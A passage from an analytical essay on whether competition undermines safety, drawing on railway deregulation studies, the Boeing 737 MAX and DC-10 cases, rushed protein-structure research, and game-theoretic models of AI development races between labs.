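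The effect of new technology is harder to separate from that of deregulation, because poor railways had been slow to buy safer equipment such as automatic switches. Steady technical progress would have reduced accidents anyway, but higher profits probably helped railways adopt the new equipment sooner. The evidence supports the view that better finances contributed substantially to the fall in accidents, though nobody has measured the effect reliably.

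### Britain after privatisation

In Britain, the government restructured the railway much more drastically. From April 1994 it split British Rail, the national operator, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, fitted trends to accident rates from 1967 to 1993 and extended them to 2003. OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Evans also wrote, gives the results:

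| Type of accident | Expected from the old trend | Actual | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as someone hit by a train | 319 | 209 | 26 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | 11.4 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 1,146 | 915 | 55 |

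Accidents were below the trend in all four groups, and the differences in the first and last rows are too large to attribute easily to chance. The last row is less informative than it looks because it includes urban metros as well as the privatised railway.

Deaths in train collisions and derailments were the exception, with 59 compared to an expected 39.6. A collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in October 1999 killed 31 people, and without it the total would have been well below the trend. The standard error for deaths was 28.9, so the excess could easily be due to chance. Luck often determines how deadly an accident is. In the Research Council of Norway's *Project results from the RISIT-programme* (2007), the transport researcher Rune Elvik reports finding no particular factor that determined whether a dangerous event became a fatal accident or remained a near miss.

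The test for fatal collisions and derailments is also weak. The standard error is 5, so an increase would have been statistically significant only if there had been about 21 of these accidents, nearly twice the expected number. Privatisation could therefore have made them noticeably more common without Evans being able to detect it.

### The broken rail at Hatfield

On 17 October 2000, a year after Ladbroke Grove, an express travelling at 185 km/h derailed near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring more than 70. Fatigue cracks, which form when heavy wheels repeatedly press on a rail, had caused the rail to break into pieces.

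British Rail had already studied this kind of cracking in the 1970s, according to Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*. A letter in December 1999 warned that the track standards of Railtrack, which owned the network, were not strict enough to prevent it. The official inquiry found that the contractor Balfour Beatty had failed to inspect and maintain the rail properly, and that Railtrack had failed to supervise the contractor. One Railtrack manager responsible for quality standards admitted knowing nothing about railway engineering, although the job description required excellent knowledge of it.

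Kemp places much of the blame on how the government had divided the industry. Damage to rails depends on both train design and track condition, but separate companies now owned the trains, ran them and maintained the track, and no single organisation was responsible for the safety of the whole system. Strict commercial contracts also prevented engineers from meeting, as they had before, to settle problems that crossed company boundaries. The track needed far more maintenance than Railtrack had budgeted for, and its publicly owned successor later replaced more rail, helped by a 200 percent increase in subsidy.

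British Rail had not managed the problem well either. Kemp notes that it never asked train designers to consider this type of cracking. But it had a technical centre that every department could consult, and a chairman accountable for the safety of the whole railway.

The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that the Hatfield and Ladbroke Grove crashes would not have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible but impossible to prove. He replies that privatisation may also have prevented other accidents, which we cannot study because they never happened. Even if privatisation caused both crashes, the other seven fatal collisions and derailments would still be fewer than the 10.8 expected from the old trend. The division of the industry could therefore have caused the Hatfield crash while the railway as a whole became safer.

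Other changes could have hidden some harm from privatisation. The Railway Inspectorate, the government's safety regulator, grew from about 35 staff in the 1980s to about 70 by March 1994, partly to prepare for privatisation. Evans's comparison therefore measures the combined effect of private ownership, divided responsibilities and closer supervision.

The Hatfield crash provides little evidence about whether competition leads firms to cut safety spending, because Railtrack owned the national network and had no rival to undercut. It does show that money and the threat of punishment may not be enough if nobody understands the danger or is responsible for dealing with it. The crash destroyed Railtrack's reputation and bankrupted the company, but the risk of such losses had not made it careful enough beforehand. Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to breaking safety law, and a court convicted Railtrack's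 successor.

### Japan and the wider trend

Evans applied the same method to Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987. Train accidents per train-kilometre had been falling by 5 percent a year since 1971. After privatisation, the rate was slightly below what it would have been had that trend continued, but the difference was not statistically significant. The very safe high-speed lines had grown from 5 to 18 percent of train-kilometres by 2006, which helped lower the average accident rate. Excluding those lines made little difference to the result.

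Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, found similar long-term improvements elsewhere. Fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 5.5 percent a year in Britain from 1967 to 2003 and by 6.3 percent a year in the European Union from 1990 to 2009. All train accidents fell by 6.5 percent a year in Japan from 1971 to 2006. The periods and definitions differ, but the similar rates in differently organised industries suggest that better technology, shared across them, mattered more than ownership.

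*Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters* cites evidence that privatisation harmed safety in particular British industries, including railways, but describes some of the research as inconclusive.

### Elvik's meta-analysis

In 2006 Elvik used a meta-analysis to statistically average earlier estimates of how deregulation affects transport safety. He searched a database of transport research and found 25 studies that gave a numerical estimate, 18 of them about the United States.

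| Type of transport | Studies | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 10 | No apparent effect on safety |
| Road | 11 | No statistically significant change |
| Rail | 2 | Improved safety |

The other two studies were about travellers switching between types of transport. Elvik found none on shipping.

A meta-analysis usually gives more weight to precise studies, by dividing each estimate by the square of its standard error:

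combined estimate = Σ(xᵢ/SEᵢ²) / Σ(1/SEᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is each study's estimate and SEᵢ is its standard error. Suppose one study finds 10 percent fewer accidents with a standard error of 5 points, and another finds 10 percent more with a standard error of 10 points. The first gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined estimate is 6 percent fewer accidents.

Combining studies reduces random error but not a mistake they all share. If ten independent studies each have a standard error of 10 points, their average has a standard error of about 3. But if all ten underestimate how fast accidents would have fallen without deregulation, the average will be just as wrong while looking much more precise. Most of the studies Elvik combined assume that earlier trends would have continued. He considered this perhaps the most reasonable assumption, provided researchers had measured the trends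 properly.

The studies were not fully independent either. All ten aviation studies examined the same reform in the same country, and many counted the same accidents. Studies of ten reforms in ten countries would have provided much stronger evidence. The two rail studies were an early version of Evans's work on Britain and Savage's on the United States, so the combined rail result adds no new data. Elvik warned that the improvement in rail safety was an association and might not be an effect of deregulation.

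Other reviewers have also found few usable studies. According to the OECD, Egan and colleagues (2007) searched for research on how privatisation affects health and safety in any industry. They identified 13,532 possible studies, but only 11 met their standards. They found no robust evidence that privatisation increased injuries, though one strong study linked it to more stress-related illness among employees when the company also cut jobs.

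Elvik's results make a large, general loss of safety after deregulation unlikely, but they cannot rule out moderate harm in a particular industry. They also apply only to reforms that left safety regulation in place, and governments often strengthened it. Britain, for example, hired more railway and bus inspectors, and the United States tightened its rules for trucks. The combined estimates therefore cannot show how the same competition would have affected safety without that regulation.

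## Races to launch first: aircraft design and scientific discovery

Most of the studies Elvik combined covered firms selling a service their rivals already offered, so being first brought little advantage. Aircraft manufacturers come closer to racing, because airlines order planes years ahead and fly them for decades. Scientists race too, since whoever publishes a discovery first gets more of the credit. The evidence on aircraft comes from detailed investigations of a few disasters, while the evidence on science comes from comparisons of thousands of similar projects.

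### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. A month later James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, told employees that Boeing would probably not put new engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s. He expected Boeing to build a new small aircraft by about the end of the decade.

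The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how that plan changed. In the spring of 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, reportedly warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 Airbus planes, half of them A320neos, but also agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing launched that plane, the 737 MAX, in August. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

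Because the 737 sits low, the decision forced Boeing to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could cause a stall. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle at which air meets the wing, but MCAS used only one of them.

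On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots could not keep the nose up, and all 189 people on board died. According to the committee's summary of the Indonesian accident report, another crew had survived the same fault the day before. A third pilot in the cockpit had told them to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

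### The promise of no simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines time and money. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 planes on order and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

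This goal influenced the design. In 2013 Boeing engineers discussed giving the MAX a backup calculation of airspeed, which the company's 787 already had and which could have helped pilots recognise a faulty sensor. A Boeing technical pilot replied that making it standard would probably jeopardise the training goal, and managers rejected the idea. That June, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact".

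In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed knew nothing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing already had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the test, and said the rules did not require disclosure.

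The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by early 2020. If avoiding simulator training saved Boeing only the $400 million it would otherwise have owed Southwest, the saving justified the financial risk only if it raised the chance of such a loss by less than about 2 percentage points. The true threshold was higher, because the promise also helped to sell planes to other airlines. But probably no one at Boeing made this calculation. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know about the ten-second test, or that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

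### How much of this was the race

There is strong evidence that competition from Airbus led Boeing to re-engine the 737. Boeing's emails also link the training goal to the rejection of a safety feature. But that goal was mainly meant to make the MAX cheaper for airlines to use, so pursuing it resembles price competition more than a race to launch first.

Boeing was also under time pressure. Managers put up clocks that counted down to the plane's first power-on and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called the clocks an "excitement generator" but also said one of its mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics and considered larger cuts to flight-test support and simulator work.

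The House committee concluded that cost and schedule pressures had undermined safety. That is a reasonable inference, but there is weaker evidence that these pressures caused the most dangerous flaw, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017, so Boeing had 15 months to act on the question. A tight schedule may have made colleagues less willing to reopen the design, but they could also have dismissed the concern because they thought pilots could handle a failure.

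Boeing could also have afforded more testing. The economist William Lazonick calculated that between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends. Researchers who look for danger in low profit margins, as Rose did for airlines, would probably have missed this case. But Boeing did need a profitable new plane, because it had lost more than $26 billion producing the 787.

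Some of the causes were older than the rivalry with the A320neo. Current and former employees told the committee that finance had gradually taken priority over engineering since Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Batteries on the 787 had also caught fire, and the NTSB found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight in that programme too.

Pressure continued after the launch. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, warned that tired workers and a rushed schedule were harming quality. According to Pierson, when he said the military would have halted production in such conditions, the general manager replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. But the crashes resulted from software that Boeing had designed years earlier, so the factory's problems do little to explain them.

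Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgements about Boeing's motives deserve more caution than the emails and interviews it quotes.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA lets certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One had agreed to the plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system. Another raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, but colleagues dismissed these concerns and the FAA never heard about them.

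In an internal survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, including over lightning protection on the 787.

Delegation weakened the check that should have limited the effects of the pressure to compete with Airbus (premise 4), though it did not create that pressure. The FAA depended for information on people whose employer would benefit from quick approval. In some cases these people broke no rule by staying silent, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification followed the regulations. The MAX case therefore differs from that of the airlines after 1978, whose safety rules covered dangers that regulators already understood. MCAS was new, and the FAA could not set suitable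 requirements for it without knowing how it worked.

### The DC-10's cargo door

McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and Lockheed's L-1011 were similar three-engined jets competing for the same airlines. The DC-10 first flew in August 1970, less than three months before the L-1011, and entered service in 1971. Its cargo doors opened outwards, and ground staff could close the rear one without fully engaging the latches. During a ground pressure test in 1970, a cargo door burst open and part of the cabin floor collapsed.

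In June 1972 the rear door came off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, but the pilots landed safely. The FAA let McDonnell Douglas recommend changes to the door instead of requiring airlines to make them. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received all the changes lost its rear door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people.

The race with Lockheed may explain why McDonnell Douglas did not redesign the door after the 1970 test. It is less likely to explain why the company did not fix the door properly after the Ontario accident, because both planes were already in service by then. The cost of repairs and the fear of losing orders are more likely reasons.

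### Why disasters are a biased sample

Investigators rarely search a manufacturer's emails unless something has gone wrong. Suppose manufacturers rushed 30 of 40 new designs, and one in ten proved deadly whether rushed or not. Three of the four deadly designs would have been rushed, even though rushing made no difference. To know whether rushing is dangerous, we would also need to study the 27 rushed designs that proved safe.

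Lockheed was in the same race as McDonnell Douglas, but its L-1011 had no similar cargo-door disaster. Airbus, like Boeing, put new engines on an old design, and by September 2020 the A320neo had flown for more than four years without a fatal crash. Competition alone was therefore not enough to produce a deadly design. But Airbus had started eight months earlier, which put it under less pressure, and the A320 stood higher off the ground, which made the engineering problem easier. Two pairs of rivals are too few to separate the effects of racing from those of management, engineering and luck.

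### Races to publish protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biology, where researchers can measure the quality of every project. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing a protein crystal, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which checks them with standard software. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's measures into one index: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data held back as a test, and how many of the model's angles are physically unlikely. Spending more time on the crystal or the model can improve these scores.

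Fear of a rival is harder to measure, so Hill and Stein used each protein's importance as a proxy, assuming that scientists expect more competition over important proteins. They estimated importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using only what was known before anyone had solved the protein's structure, such as its type, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

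Important proteins attracted more races. Hill and Stein counted a race when a second team had already deposited a nearly identical structure by the time the first team's became public. About 6 percent of the less important proteins were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the important ones. Scientists also took about two and a half months less, or 11 percent, to get from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure when the protein was important. These structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

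The races that Hill and Stein could observe cannot alone explain this large gap in quality. If they did, the additional 3.8 percent of structures would have to be about 17 standard deviations worse than the rest, which is impossible in practice. Most of any effect of competition must therefore come from scientists who feared a rival, whether or not one appeared. That is plausible in a secretive field, but it means the study measures competition only indirectly.

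### Difficult proteins and careless scientists

Hill and Stein controlled for each protein's size, which strongly predicts quality, because important proteins might be harder to solve. They also compared projects led by the same researcher to test whether careless scientists choose important topics. The table applies their estimates to the same gap in importance.

| Comparison | Difference in quality, in standard deviations |
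|---|---|
| All university and industry projects | −0.67 |
| Controlling for protein size | −0.61 |
| Projects led by the same researcher | −0.49 |
| Same researcher, controlling for size | −0.45 |

About two-thirds of the difference remains after both adjustments. The evidence on speed is weaker. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same researcher, the time saved fell to about six weeks and was no longer statistically significant. They also could not observe how long scientists spent growing the crystals, which is often the slowest step.

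Their best test uses publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose mission is to map many kinds of proteins. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to fear losing a race. If quality fell for important proteins only because those proteins were harder, it should have fallen just as steeply for these groups. It fell less steeply, and the groups spent slightly longer on important proteins. They also worked faster overall, partly because they often did not write a paper, so speed alone does not explain poor quality.

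Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, randomly varying how much competition they perceived. Those who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. The randomization rules out differences in project difficulty as an explanation, though survey answers may not match behaviour in the laboratory.

Scientists seem to rush even when second place is worth a good deal. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though winners received more attention. In Hill and Stein's model of the choice between speed and quality, scientists rush more when the winner's advantage is larger.

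Together, these tests are the best evidence so far that racing makes people less careful (premise 2). The cost in this field was mostly money. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. A scientist who publishes a rough structure also risks much less than a manufacturer whose plane crashes, and no regulator has to approve the work first. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in an industry where mistakes kill people.

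## Models of an AI race

A company that rushes to build a very powerful AI system could cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself. Economists and AI researchers have used game theory to examine whether fear of such a disaster would make competing developers careful enough. In most of their models it would not, because each developer also fears that a rival will get there first. The models show which facts about a race matter most, though they cannot establish how companies really behave.

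### Two developers and one prize

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two developers each choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Developer i wins the race with probability

½ + b(sⱼ − sᵢ)

where sⱼ is its rival's level of safety. The winner's AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's s. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

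Here b measures how much lowering safety helps a developer win, and e measures how bad losing is. If b is 1, a developer that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If e is 0, a developer doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose both developers choose the same s, and one then cuts its safety by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by bd, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it d/2. Neither developer wants to change its safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

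s* = 1/(2be)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

| How much a shortcut helps (b) | How bad losing is (e) | Safety (s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, each developer has an expected payoff of 0.25. Both would get 0.5 if they chose full safety. But if one did so, the other could cut its safety to 0.75, win three times out of four and raise its payoff to 0.56. Each therefore has a reason to cut safety, even though both end up worse off when they both do.

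The pressure in this model comes entirely from delay, unlike in the spending model for an ordinary market. The result also requires that shortcuts give a developer an advantage. If customers preferred the safer product so strongly that b was negative, both developers would choose full safety.

### Racing to the precipice

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. As in the illustration, the winner's safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, and e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

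Skimping on safety can easily decide the race when µ is low, but it gains a team little when µ is high, because the teams then differ so much in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for n teams under three assumptions about what the teams know:

- No team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each chooses s = µ/(en).
- Each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
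- Every team knows every capability. The strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case safety cannot exceed 1. With two teams and µ = 1/b, the first formula matches the one in the illustration.

The third formula comes from the leader's need to discourage the second team. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e). It gives up if losing is worth at least as much as winning, which requires s ≤ Δ/e. A leader with a small lead therefore has to take large risks to stay ahead.

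The table applies the formulas for the total risk of disaster to an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Additional teams usually raise the risk, with two exceptions. If teams know nothing about capabilities and µ is at least en, all of them choose full safety, and another team makes no difference unless it pushes en above µ. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, more teams lower the risk, because only weak teams choose less than full safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

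More enmity never makes the race safer. With two teams and µ = 1, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 0 to 50 percent if teams know nothing, and to 67 percent in the other two cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

The most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows its own capabilities or its rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

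### When information makes a race safer

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces the result about information to two extreme assumptions: the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In the paper's own model, a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory, and losers' systems can also do harm.

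In this model, publishing every team's capability is more dangerous than keeping it private only if a small lead nearly decides the race. Otherwise publishing is often safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra risks that closely matched teams take. The race becomes more dangerous the more the losing team's safety precautions matter, partly because weaker teams take fewer precautions and partly because each team relies on the other's caution.

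Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can respond to what another does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each improvement raises profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and a firm that stops can still earn money from what it has built.

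If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither pushes its technology beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will follow. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may rationally continue until disaster strikes. The same is true if each firm thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop.

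Faster news can also do harm, because each firm may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first. But in general, information helps when developers can respond to each other's restraint. If they make only a single, irreversible choice, they mainly use it to work out how much safety they must give up to win.

### Leaders, laggards and firms that wait

A developer's position in the race may affect how careful it is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version it understands well, or deploy a more powerful and riskier one. The key assumption is that, at a given level of knowledge, more power always means more danger.

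A state that is far behind does not gamble by cutting corners on safety, because it would probably lose anyway. A state that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not gamble either. The most dangerous laggard is highly hostile and close enough to win by cutting corners. If that laggard catches up, the risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble. When hostility is lower, a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

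Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the most powerful version of a technology has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, so both states deploy a weaker version with a 5 percent chance. If research reduces the powerful version's risk to 20 percent, a state might switch to it, raising the actual risk from 5 to 20 percent. Further research would eventually bring the powerful version's risk below 5 percent.

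*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that falling behind matters. Pairs of human participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round.

The study varied only the danger of the unsafe option. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose the unsafe option would advance 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for an opponent who always chose the safe one. Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of losing everything at the end, up to a maximum that the study set at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

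Players' choices depended partly on their attitudes to risk, and also on their early moves, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. But a careless player could ruin only their own result, whereas an AI disaster could also harm rivals and outsiders. The players also had far less at stake than an AI company.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product immediately or test it privately and release it later. A firm sometimes prefers to release second, but a large advantage for the first to release can lead both to release too early. This is more likely if their technologies are similar, because a firm whose product is safe then expects its rival's to be safe too, and has more to gain by releasing first.

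But similar technologies also let each firm learn from the other's release. If private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first, and fewer products come out early than would maximise their joint profit. This result depends on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. Waiting for a rival to experiment is much less attractive if the experiment could end in a permanent catastrophe.

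### More developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely.

If there are enough firms, all of them may race even though each expects to lose from the technology's arrival. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its rivals alone create a 30 percent chance of one. If it stays out, its expected loss is 30. If joining raises the chance of catastrophe to 31 percent but gives the firm a one-in-five chance of winning 70 if there is no catastrophe, its expected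 loss falls to about 21. The firm therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

In this model, more resources make firms faster. They also make a catastrophe more likely if there are many firms, but less likely if there are few enough. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms and increase it in an industry with few.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5 percent. Slower progress gives that research more time to reduce the danger. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

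| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the race, by at least

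Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures for three labs, the formula gives 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule the figure is only 0.25 percent, because no lab loses its place in the race when the delay applies to everyone.

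These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at exactly that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be for labs to race that fast, but not whether it is that strong. Labs in the model also gain nothing from serving customers during the race. The common rule would nearly stop capability research, and it might be very hard to enforce.

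Gan's model holds safety spending fixed, so competition reduces safety only by reducing the time available. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two rivals such as the United States and China, similarly assumes that safety knowledge grows at a rate neither rival can change. Such models can be used to study whether competition makes developers hurry, but not whether it makes them cut their safety budgets.

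### Slowing down together

Companies face a collective action problem if they would prefer a safer race but none wants to slow down alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that many AI companies are in this position. It recommends correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of companies' work to oversight, and rewarding companies that follow safety standards.

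The time left in the race may determine whether such cooperation can last. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) models a race in which careful developers pay a cost and move more slowly, while careless ones move faster but risk a disaster that harms only themselves. Successful strategies spread through the population, as in biological evolution. When the finish is near, the prize matters most and carelessness spreads. A prize of 100 adds 20 a round to the winner's income if the race lasts 5 rounds, but only 0.2 if it lasts 500. When the finish is far away, developers can sustain safety by being careful only as long as others are.

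Developers may also cooperate because they fear a catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose between racing and safety, and a catastrophe can be much worse for them than losing. If the catastrophe is bad enough for both, each chooses safety whatever the other does. In a less extreme case, both would rather pause than race, but each fears the other will take advantage of a pause.

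*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Danger arises only when AI capabilities exceed what that knowledge can handle. If the danger from going further is low, both firms race. If it is high, a permanent race is not stable, and in at least one stable outcome the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, so the firms' expectations matter.

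Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if both raced and by 2 percent if both held back to keep pace with safety. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the firms do better when both hold back once that risk exceeds 2 percent a year. But each could still gain by racing while the other holds back, so they may still race even if both would prefer that neither did. The temptation is stronger when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

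Researchers disagree about what happens if one lab slows down by itself. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors predict that rivals will slow down too if the lab's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps if it loses. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times as large. With four, it must be more than eight times as large, and otherwise they speed up. One lab slowing down by itself therefore achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

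Gan finds that if all labs published their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs could publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

### When safety helps a developer compete

Most of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat this as something that can vary. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, p, and safety:

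safety = A·Xᵅ·p^(−θ)

Here X is the computing power used for safety, A measures how productive it is, and α measures how quickly safety improves as X rises. Safety is measured as the odds that a developer causes no disaster. The key number, θ, is positive if more capable systems are harder to make safe and negative if improving performance also improves safety, as might happen with self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe.

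Suppose a developer has odds of 4 to 1 against causing a disaster, which is an 80 percent chance of safety, and then quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. If each improves with the square root of spending, the result depends on θ:

| θ | New odds of safety | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

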